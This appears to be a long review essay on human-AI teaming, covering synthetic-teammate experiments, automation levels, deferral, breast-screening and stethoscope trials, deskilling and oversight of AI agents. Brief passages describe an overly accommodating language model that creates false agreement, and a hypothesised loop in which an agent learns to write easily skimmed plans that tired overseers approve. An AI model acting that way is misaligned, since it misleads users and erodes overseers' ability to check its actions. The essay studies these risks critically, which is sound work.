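McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that teams with the synthetic pilot did as well on their missions as novice human teams but processed targets less efficiently. The gap between 293 and 249 could be due to chance, and ten teams of each kind are too few to show that the two were equal. The experimenter's teams improved with practice, however, while the teams with the synthetic pilot got worse over time.

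In 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, the synthetic pilot scored 889, well above the average human pilot. With people in those roles, it scored 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, because in four missions the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Even so, a developer who had seen only the test runs would have expected the pilot to perform better with people than it did.

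Teams with the synthetic pilot overcame about 40% of the roadblocks they met. Cooke and colleagues' odds ratios imply that novice teams overcame roughly 53% and the experimenter's teams roughly 82%. Chance could explain the difference between the synthetic and novice teams, but it is unlikely to explain why the experimenter's teams did better than both.

People might also work badly with an AI because they know it is one. An earlier experiment by the same group is somewhat reassuring. All 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Performance did not differ significantly, and the teams told this liked their pilot more. However, 90% of the participants told that the pilot was synthetic said afterwards that they had suspected a human, though the question may have prompted some of these answers.

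### Why it mattered that the pilot didn't offer information

Researchers who study teams distinguish pushing information (offering it unasked) from pulling it (asking for it). When a photographer has to ask for the aircraft's height, the team sends two messages instead of one. In another experiment, chat messages waited 10.5 seconds on average before their recipients opened them, and teams with shorter delays performed better. If each of 12 targets needs three exchanges, and each exchange begins with a request that a teammate could have anticipated, those requests add 378 seconds of waiting, more than six minutes of a 40-minute mission. Some of that time would overlap with other work, but a photographer waiting for an answer may also fly past her target.

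Worse, people can ask only for information they know they lack. If the pilot has changed course to avoid a hazard, the photographer has no reason to ask about the change until her camera shows the wrong stretch of ground.

Teams with the synthetic pilot averaged 14.9 status updates, compared with 19.3 for novice teams and 25.5 for the experimenter's teams. As the human-piloted teams gained experience, they asked fewer questions about one another's status. The number fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in novice teams but barely changed in synthetic teams, from 5.5 to 5.8. The synthetic teams gave fewer updates and asked fewer questions than the others, and they didn't learn to coordinate better. This is a simpler description of the figures than the one Cooke and colleagues give, which is that synthetic teams pulled (requested) information more than they pushed (offered) it.

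Demir and colleagues go further and conclude that the lack of anticipation and coordination caused the poorer awareness. The experiment gives some support for this. The experimenter's script limited him to the kind of language an AI might use, and his teams still did best by a wide margin, which suggests that timing matters more than fluency. But he was also a better pilot than the novices or the AI, and as a person he could understand whatever his teammates wrote, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of his timing.

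Today's language models wouldn't need message templates, but a model that only answered questions, even perfectly, would leave the photographer in much the same position.

An AI teammate doesn't necessarily reduce team awareness. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, mixed teams of people and AI did better than all-human teams on team awareness and overall score. Another study, with a different task and a different AI, had the opposite result, so neither supports a general rule about which kind of team does better.

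### Can an AI be aware of anything?

Some researchers reject the idea of sharing awareness with an AI because they think only a person can be aware of what a machine's data mean. Neville Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2006 that awareness belongs to a whole system, including its instruments and software. Endsley objected to attributing awareness to technology, arguing that a display contains information without understanding it. Yet the National Academies committee she chaired wants AI systems to go beyond what displays do by modeling the situation and predicting how it will develop.

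Researchers can use a simulator to settle much of what matters for design without knowing whether the planner is conscious. Suppose they increase the headwind. If the planner's wind figure changes but its route and fuel forecast don't, it has only data. If it drops the last bridge from its route and warns the pilot before she asks, it has done what Endsley's third level requires of a person.

The sceptics are right that, in practice, a team may treat the AI's picture of the situation as a replacement for the pilot's, even though she has to take over if the AI fails and answer for what happens.

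Language models add the risk that a person and an AI only seem to agree. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend Endsley's theory to agents based on language models and warn that an overly accommodating AI can create false confidence. If the pilot writes that the fuel will last and the planner politely agrees, they seem to share an understanding, but the planner may have added nothing to her guess. The assistant that copied physicians' diagnoses in the diagnosis trial did something similar. Lou and colleagues propose a research framework but report no new experiment, so how often this happens in crews has yet to be measured.

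### Shared knowledge or good interaction?

Cooke doubts that teams mainly need shared understanding. In her theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking consists of its members' interactions. A team can have all the knowledge it needs, properly distributed among its members, and still fail because nobody passes on the right fact in time. On this view, researchers should study who tells what to whom, and when, instead of comparing what each member knows.

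The experiment with the supposedly synthetic pilot provides some evidence for this. The researchers asked participants how closely pairs of terms from the task, such as altitude and zoom, were related, and used the answers to measure how similar and how accurate teammates' knowledge was. Neither measure changed significantly between the first mission and the last, while the observers' ratings of teamwork rose from 1.74 to about 3.1 out of 5. The teams seem to have learned to work together without coming to think more alike. But there were only 20 teams, the researchers had to discard some of the answers because of a mistake in the list of terms, and ratings of word pairs may miss the knowledge that matters in flight.

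The committee also cites several studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance, which supports Endsley's position. Shared knowledge and interaction are more closely connected than the dispute suggests. The pilot has to know that the photographer's camera settings depend on height in order to tell her about a change before she asks. And if the height is on everybody's screen, nobody has to send a message about it. Cooke's claim that shared knowledge isn't enough seems well founded. Her stronger claim, that interaction is the team's thinking, is harder to test because good interaction usually requires some knowledge of other people's jobs.

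A developer who agrees with Endsley would start with displays that give the crew a common picture, while one who agrees with Cooke would work on when the AI speaks up and have crews practise with it, including in unexpected situations. Researchers have rarely studied practice over longer periods. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 and found that most dealt with roles and coordination, while few looked at how teams form or improve in the long run.

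### What would settle the question

Researchers could put a language-model agent in the pilot's seat and independently vary whether the crew has a shared display and whether the agent offers information unasked. The agent should fly equally well in all four versions, which was not the case in Cooke's experiment. Some missions would freeze for questions, and others would have roadblocks but no freezes, because an interruption may itself prompt people to check the situation. In a few missions, the agent would fail halfway through, and the researchers would time how long a person needed to take over safely.

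The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. If scores varied as much as they did in those experiments, researchers would need roughly 70 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 45-point difference in mission score, about the gap between the synthetic and novice teams.

If offering information improved the handling of roadblocks but not the answers at the freezes, that would support Cooke's account. If the shared display improved both while the crew exchanged no more messages than before, that would support Endsley's. If neither offering information nor the display made much difference once the agent flew as well as the experimenter had, much of his teams' lead probably came from his flying, and developers would do better to improve the agent's flying.

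## Who should do which part of the work?

On the flood survey, the AI planner chose the route, the pilot flew and the sensor operator ran the camera. Whoever divided the work this way could instead have let the pilot choose the route or the AI fly. Reported results have tended to be better in experiments where people and AI did separate parts of a task, but these experiments don't show who should do which part.

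### Fitts's list

The best-known early answer comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which included a list comparing people with the machines of the day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, which ran roughly as follows.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
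|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Deduction, including calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
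| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors listed what people do better and what machines do better, but warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also noted that the choice of what to automate might depend on cost, training and the upkeep of operators' skills, as well as on whether a person or a machine does the task better. Several of the strengths they listed for people are now strengths of machines. Computers store far more than anyone can remember, and a heart-murmur tool recognises patterns of sound.

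Critics add that the list ignores fatigue, job satisfaction, and tasks that people and machines do equally well or badly. De Winter and Dodou reply that a theory should be simple, and that this one captures the main regularity, which is that people automate what machines do better. They defend the list as an explanation of past decisions, not as a guide for engineers.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automating one part of the work changes the rest, because people adapt their skills and routines to the automation. If a surgery uses the murmur tool to classify heart sounds, the doctor has new tasks, such as judging whether a recording is good enough and explaining to a patient a murmur that she didn't hear herself. She also listens less, so the list of what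 she does better than the tool changes too. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and automation can work well together.

They are right about how automation changes work, but a surgery that buys the tool still has to decide whether the tool may order scans by itself. The useful lesson is to compare the jobs people will have after the change, including any new ones, rather than the abilities they had before it.

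### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, rather than assigning the whole task to either a person or a machine.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The tool amplifies the heart sound | The tool picks the seconds worth analysing and discards the rest |
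| Analysing it | The tool draws a graph of the sound | The tool reports a murmur |
| Choosing an action | The tool lists the options: scan, repeat the recording, wait | The tool chooses a scan |
| Carrying it out | The tool fills in the referral form | The tool sends it |

For the choice of action, they used a ten-point scale that Sheridan helped develop in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it in time. At higher levels it acts first and tells her afterwards, or only if she asks, and at level 10 it acts without involving her at all. A small step on the scale can make a big difference. If the doctor is at lunch and doesn't respond, her patient is booked for a scan at level 6 but not at level 5.

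Some researchers have dismissed such scales as unscientific, or as another attempt to treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies committee cites replies by Kaber and Endsley, who argue that levels can change during a task and that designers still have to choose one. That seems right, but it shows only that the scale describes a real choice. We need evidence to tell whether the scale also predicts what will happen to the people involved.

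### The harder they fall

Bainbridge described how badly people take over from a machine they have only been watching. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies committee traces it to poor monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and people taking in less when they aren't doing the work.

The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a failure, when people had to do the task by hand. The correlation with situation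 awareness was −0.29. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

Designers can calculate this trade-off. Suppose a more automated version of a system cuts errors in normal operation from 5 to 3 per 100 cases, but raises them during a breakdown from 20 to 50. It prevents 2 errors per 100 normal cases and adds 30 per 100 cases during breakdowns, so it is better only if breakdowns affect less than about 6% of cases. The limit is lower if errors during a breakdown do more damage than errors in normal operation.

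Few of the 18 experiments used professionals in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, where software helped them carry out procedures to varying degrees. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no loss of performance when something failed. They concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work.

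Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. A valve stuck, but the software kept working, so one would expect it to help. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The study had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

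The first objection is strong if we want to know what happens when support disappears. But a plant manager also wants to know how crews cope with a stuck valve. The study is reassuring on that point, although it was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had sometimes defined automation failure too narrowly and sometimes too broadly, and they used three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work.

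The question of who should do which part of the work is even more open for the general public. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers established these effects with trained operators doing limited tasks, while nearly a billion people, most of them untrained, now use generative AI for almost anything.

One partial remedy is to move tasks back and forth between the person and the system. In adaptive automation the system decides when to hand a task back, and in adaptable automation the person does. According to the National Academies committee, periods of manual work have helped people stay engaged and retain their skills. In the few studies that compared the two, people generally did better when they controlled the switching, since they could prepare for it. However, an operator may be too busy to change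 the setting when she most needs to.

### Passing a case to a person

Work can also be divided by case. Deferral is a rule by which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. If every error costs the same, the system should defer when

person's chance of being right − cost of asking > AI's chance of being right

The penalty for asking is measured in the same units, so a penalty of 0.05 means the hospital would give up five correct answers in a hundred to save the person's time.

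Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are easy for the AI and 40 are hard.

| | 60 easy cases | 40 hard cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 55% | 79 |
| Person alone | 80% | 75% | 78 |
| AI takes the easy cases, person the hard ones | 95% | 75% | 87 |
| The same, if the person's skill declines | 95% | 65% | 83 |

Dividing the cases between the person and the AI produces eight more correct answers than the AI gets alone, even though neither becomes more accurate. Asking the person about a hard case is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is below 0.20. If her accuracy on hard cases falls to 65%, that limit drops to 0.10, and at 55% there is no reason to ask her.

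Abstention uses only half of this rule, because it depends on the model's confidence and ignores the person's accuracy. A model that is 60% sure should still keep the case if the available doctor would be right only half the time. Computer scientists have therefore used past cases to train systems to recognize when the person is more likely to be right. In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues described one such system, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine*. On past mammograms from British screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two people, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by two thirds. But a test on past cases can't show how radiologists would behave once they knew that a machine had chosen which cases they read.

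The gain also depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the system misclassifies 10 hard cases as easy and 10 easy cases as hard, the total falls from 87 to 83.5. A fault that makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence is worse, because those cases never reach a person.

Another arrangement avoids sorting the cases. The person and the AI judge every case separately, and a second person decides when the two disagree. If everyone's errors are independent and the cases are yes-or-no questions, this gets about 87 cases right in the example, the same as perfect sorting. But it takes about 133 human judgements per 100 cases instead of 40, and it will do worse if people and AI find the same cases hard.

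### What happened in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence on dividing real work between people and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial did this for about half of its nearly 106,000 women. For the others, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

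| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernström and colleagues reported the first four rows in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The extra cancers could have been mostly slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI, but the result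 met the trial's goal of showing that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

This is strong evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets, but not for letting AI clear mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every one. The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, and the marks may account for many of the extra cancers detected. It tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, and didn't follow the readers long enough to show whether years of working with the scores would change how they read mammograms.

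### Should the person see the AI's answer?

In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's assessment of the cases it sent them. Earlier experiments suggest this is not always wise. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their assessments. On average, the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the assessments, but uncertain ones made them worse.

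The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also showed correlation neglect, treating its prediction as independent evidence although it was based partly on what they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

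In the worked example, suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer for every case. She scores 88% on the easy cases, because she overrules the AI too often, and 72% on the hard ones, because it misleads her. Overall she gets about 82 cases right, which is better than she or the AI does alone. But if they had divided the cases and she had never seen the AI's answers, they would have got five more right.

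Giving AI advice only to those who need it is difficult. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 140 radiologists and found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a newer experiment on fact-checking, supports a similar division of work. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the rest. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Showing them the prediction on the uncertain cases did no harm this time, but the benefit was negligible. So the case for dividing the work is stronger than the case for hiding the AI's opinion. MASAI's good results don't contradict either idea, since nobody tried the same sorting without the scores and marks.

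### Skills that people stop using

All these calculations treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, so their accuracy may depend on how the work is divided.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for some patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily.

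A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres without the tool, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period counting those done with AI, and tired doctors find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the tool was introduced. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that something else had changed too.

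Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without the tool. The study doesn't show which happened, so it is unclear whether the doctors need practice to recover a lost skill or more care when switching between aided and unaided work.

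Under deferral, a person who gets only hard cases no longer sees the ordinary ones that beginners learn from. In the worked example, the hospital could send her 6 of the 60 easy cases, chosen at random. She is 15 points less accurate on those than the AI, so this would lose 0.9 correct answers per 100 cases. The practice would make up for that loss if it kept her accuracy on hard cases a little over two points higher than it would otherwise be. Alternatively, the hospital could have her judge those six cases but use the AI's answers, which would take her time without losing any correct answers.

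### When the AI carries out a whole task

An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. The four stages then repeat dozens of times, often faster than anyone can read. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. Here are the levels for an agent that rearranges a surgery's appointments when a doctor is ill.

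| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The receptionist decides on each change, and the agent drafts the messages |
| Collaborator | They both move appointments, and each can take over from the other |
| Consultant | The agent makes the plan and asks her which patients shouldn't wait |
| Approver | The agent makes the changes but asks before it cancels an urgent appointment |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and she can read the log or stop it |

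They stress that the level is a choice for the designer, since a very capable agent can still ask permission for everything.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks in 104 occupations. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. These answers show which arrangements people are likely to accept, but they are weaker evidence of which ones would work, since a worker may want to keep a task she does badly or give away one she needs to practise.

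The way people use agents doesn't fit neatly into the five roles. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures come from the product's maker and don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

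Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. To judge how well users catch harmful actions, one also needs to know which requests they approve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests would do damage. A user who rejects those 20, and 50 others that she would rather handle differently, approves 93%. A user who pays no attention and rejects 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 harmful actions.

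### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that inattention is the more likely outcome, because developers rely on users to oversee agents while building agents that make oversight harder. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe, from a dense record that grows faster than she can read it. After enough requests for approval, she develops approval fatigue and stops paying close attention. She also gets less practice at the work, so she becomes worse at judging it.

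They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write plans that are easy to skim, and users will approve more of them while checking them less carefully.

A study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, directly supports the first part of the argument. It found that experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that overseers lose their skills comes largely from people who used AI for other purposes, such as writing essays, and from workers' own reports. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one.

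To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they answer that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. The Claude Code figures are weak evidence against this answer, since experienced users were still intervening. To the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, they answer that a tired user won't read them. Even if better training made agents safe enough to need no oversight, somebody would still have to judge whether that had happened, ideally using evidence other than the approval of tired users.

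Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers can limit what the agent may do alone, so that it asks only about decisions that need judgement, and group related steps for review. Employers can rotate staff, schedule work without AI, and avoid having an overseer who profits from approving the output. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures together, and some have had mixed results. For example, they recommend that users record their own view before seeing the AI's, but this did not help overall in the heart-sound and diagnosis experiments.

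Planting known errors in the agent's output seems more promising, because it directly measures how many errors the overseer catches. If an employer plants two harmless errors a day, an overseer who catches 30 of 40 over four weeks has a detection rate of 75%, with a plausible range of roughly 62% to 88%. That is enough to tell whether she needs a break or a different job. Planting errors is also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff might reasonably want a say in who sees the results.

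### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Developers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

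These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". For high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

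The list of abilities is sensible, but a company could provide a stop button and a training course and still have an overseer who notices nothing. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what they require. Even a stop button may not be enough for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to supervise systems that work at superhuman speed, that some actions cannot be undone, and that oversight can cost so much that it removes the reason for using an agent. A regulator could close part of the gap between required and actual oversight by asking companies to report how often their overseers catch planted errors, as well as to describe their controls.

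### Testing a division of labour over time

Most of this evidence covers a few hours or months, while skills may change over years. A better trial would randomly assign clinics to one of three arrangements: doctors working without AI, doctors with AI advice on every case, or AI sorting the cases and passing some to doctors without its opinion. Every few months, all the doctors would work for a week without AI, and the researchers would compare their results with those from the start of the trial. A week would also help to separate habit from lost skill, since only a habit should fade over those days.

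The researchers would need about 1,900 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 24%, and more because each doctor performs many. A national screening programme could reach that number. If unaided detection fell only in the clinics with AI, hospitals would have to include the cost of unaided practice in the price of the tool. If it fell in all the clinics or in none, the Polish result probably had another cause.

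An employer could test in weeks how often staff should be asked to approve an AI agent's work. It would randomly assign staff to approve every step, only the consequential steps, or whole batches of work, and plant the same harmless errors for each group. About 170 planted errors per group would be enough to detect a rise in the share caught from 50% to 65%, though more would be needed if each person saw many of them. If people who approved fewer steps caught more errors, most permission requests would be harmful, and developers should remove them.

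## Does involving users in development make AI more reliable in use?

Google changed the labels and alarm threshold of its prostate assistant on the advice of pathologists. Testing whether those changes prevented wrong diagnoses would have required building a second assistant without the pathologists' help and comparing the two. Few projects have the resources to do that, so advocates of user involvement often point to other signs of success, such as user satisfaction. Four outcomes need to be distinguished, shown here for a heart-murmur tool that doctors have helped to design.

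| Outcome | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Doctors' ratings of the tool | Doctors may like a tool that is often wrong |
| Adoption | The share of suitable patients they examine with it | Doctors may use it often and accept its errors |
| Task performance | The share of all suitable patients who get the right decision | A good average can hide a few disasters |
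| Safety | Serious disease missed, and harm from needless tests | Serious harm is rare, so it takes many patients to measure |

User satisfaction and adoption can move in the opposite direction from task performance and safety. Doctors who helped to design a tool may be proud of it and use it every day, but question its answers less. Another tool may prevent many mistakes but irritate its users. Reliability in use depends on task performance and safety. Adoption matters because a tool can't help patients if doctors don't use it, and satisfaction matters partly because it affects adoption.

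### Four decades of research on ordinary software

Research on user participation goes back furthest in information systems, the field that studies software in organisations. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, pooled 82 studies and found participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It had a stronger effect on attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction and use, than on productivity, which includes project quality and team performance. They concluded that participation alone may not be enough to improve results significantly.

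Hwang and Thorn's earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, *The effect of user engagement on system success*, found a similar pattern. User participation correlated moderately with system quality, use, satisfaction and benefits to the organisation, but only minimally with the system's impact on individual users, which is the measure closest to task performance.

The relationship between user participation and system success varies widely across studies. *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) collected 50 studies that related success to the development process, mainly to user participation. The correlations ran from −0.47 to 0.69, and 47 of the studies reported only positive ones. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that about 74% of projects with above-median participation also have above-median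 success. The figure is about 60% for a correlation of 0.3 and 34% for −0.47.

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Its abstract reports 52 studies with positive results, 12 with negative and 23 with uncertain, while the body of the paper reports 59, 7 and 21. Most were positive on either count. But a count gives a small survey that found a slight benefit the same weight as a large experiment that found none, so it shows only the overall direction of the evidence.

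In their review, Bano and Zowghi also found no convincing evidence that any one stage of development was the most effective time to involve users, although many researchers believe that early involvement works best. Nor did they find a general answer to how much involvement is enough.

### Why users' ratings may flatter participation

User satisfaction is the most common measure of success in this research. Abelein and Paech identified seven relationships that researchers had tested on more than 1,000 people in total. All seven concerned satisfaction, use, ease of use or the forms of participation themselves, not the quality of the system or its data.

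Ratings can make participation look more beneficial than it is, especially when the same person reports both how much she took part and how good the software is. Suppose participation has no effect, but a worker's general feelings about her employer account for 30% of the variation in each answer. The two answers will then have a correlation of 0.3, which could be mistaken for a sizable benefit of participation.

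Involving users can also make them more satisfied without changing the product. Bano and Zowghi describe research in which it did so by giving users a sense of control. Users who take part may also form more realistic expectations, so the finished system disappoints them less. One study in their review raised the possibility that developers might manipulate users into accepting a system that doesn't meet their needs.

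However, Abelein and Paech suggest that participation can raise users' expectations, which would lower their ratings of the same product. How well a project is going may also affect whether users are involved, since teams on well-run projects may find it easier to recruit users, and teams on failing projects may bring them in to help save the project.

In the body of Bano and Zowghi's review, 31 of the 46 surveys (67%) had positive results, as did 28 of the 41 studies that used other methods (68%). Surveys alone therefore don't explain the favourable record. Only about 40% of case studies had positive results. Case studies cover projects in more detail, so they may reveal problems that a questionnaire misses.

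Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary business software, which follows written rules. An AI tool's wrong answers look like its right ones, so a rise in satisfaction could do harm if it came with more overreliance. A doctor who has spent a year helping to build a tool might know its weaknesses better than anyone, or she might be reluctant to see them, and we can't tell which from satisfaction ratings.

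### An AI stethoscope that doctors rarely used

TRICORDER, the British stethoscope trial, shows how adoption can limit how much an AI tool achieves. Kelshiker and colleagues randomly assigned 205 general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients in total, either to receive AI stethoscopes and training (96 practices) or to carry on as usual (109). During a heart examination, the device recorded 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, then gave yes-or-no answers on whether the patient had a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, or valve disease.

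After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in practices with AI-enabled stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the results are compatible with a rate between 14% lower and 2% higher. The researchers had also hoped that doctors would find more cases before patients were hospitalised, but that didn't differ significantly either. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease didn't rise significantly.

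The 972 clinicians who used the AI stethoscopes recorded 12,725 examinations in a year, which is about 13 per clinician and fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that by the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or were using them infrequently.

How often doctors use a device can matter more than how accurate its algorithms are, as some invented figures show. Suppose 100 patients with undiagnosed valve disease have a heart examination. Doctors would find 50 of them without the device and 90 if they used it every time. If they use it for one patient in ten, they find 54. A perfect device used equally rarely would raise that to only 55, but using the existing one for six patients in ten would raise it to 74.

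Kelshiker, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, says the AI stethoscope added steps to routine care and didn't work well with the practices' electronic health records. False alarms may also have put some doctors off. Digital Health reports that two thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan, although the researchers attribute the device's limited impact to those practical barriers.

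### What the favourable comparison shows

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the device with similar patients at the control practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley gives the results in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Heart failure was diagnosed 2.33 times as often among the examined patients (interval 1.28 to 4.26), atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often, and valve disease 1.92 times as often.

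The trial assigned practices at random, but doctors then used the stethoscope at their own discretion, so this comparison was not randomised. Doctors are more likely to use it when they already suspect a problem, and the researchers could match patients only on information in their records. Lumley adds that they could trace the records of only about half the examined patients. The controls had seen a doctor face to face at least once, but hadn't necessarily had their hearts examined.

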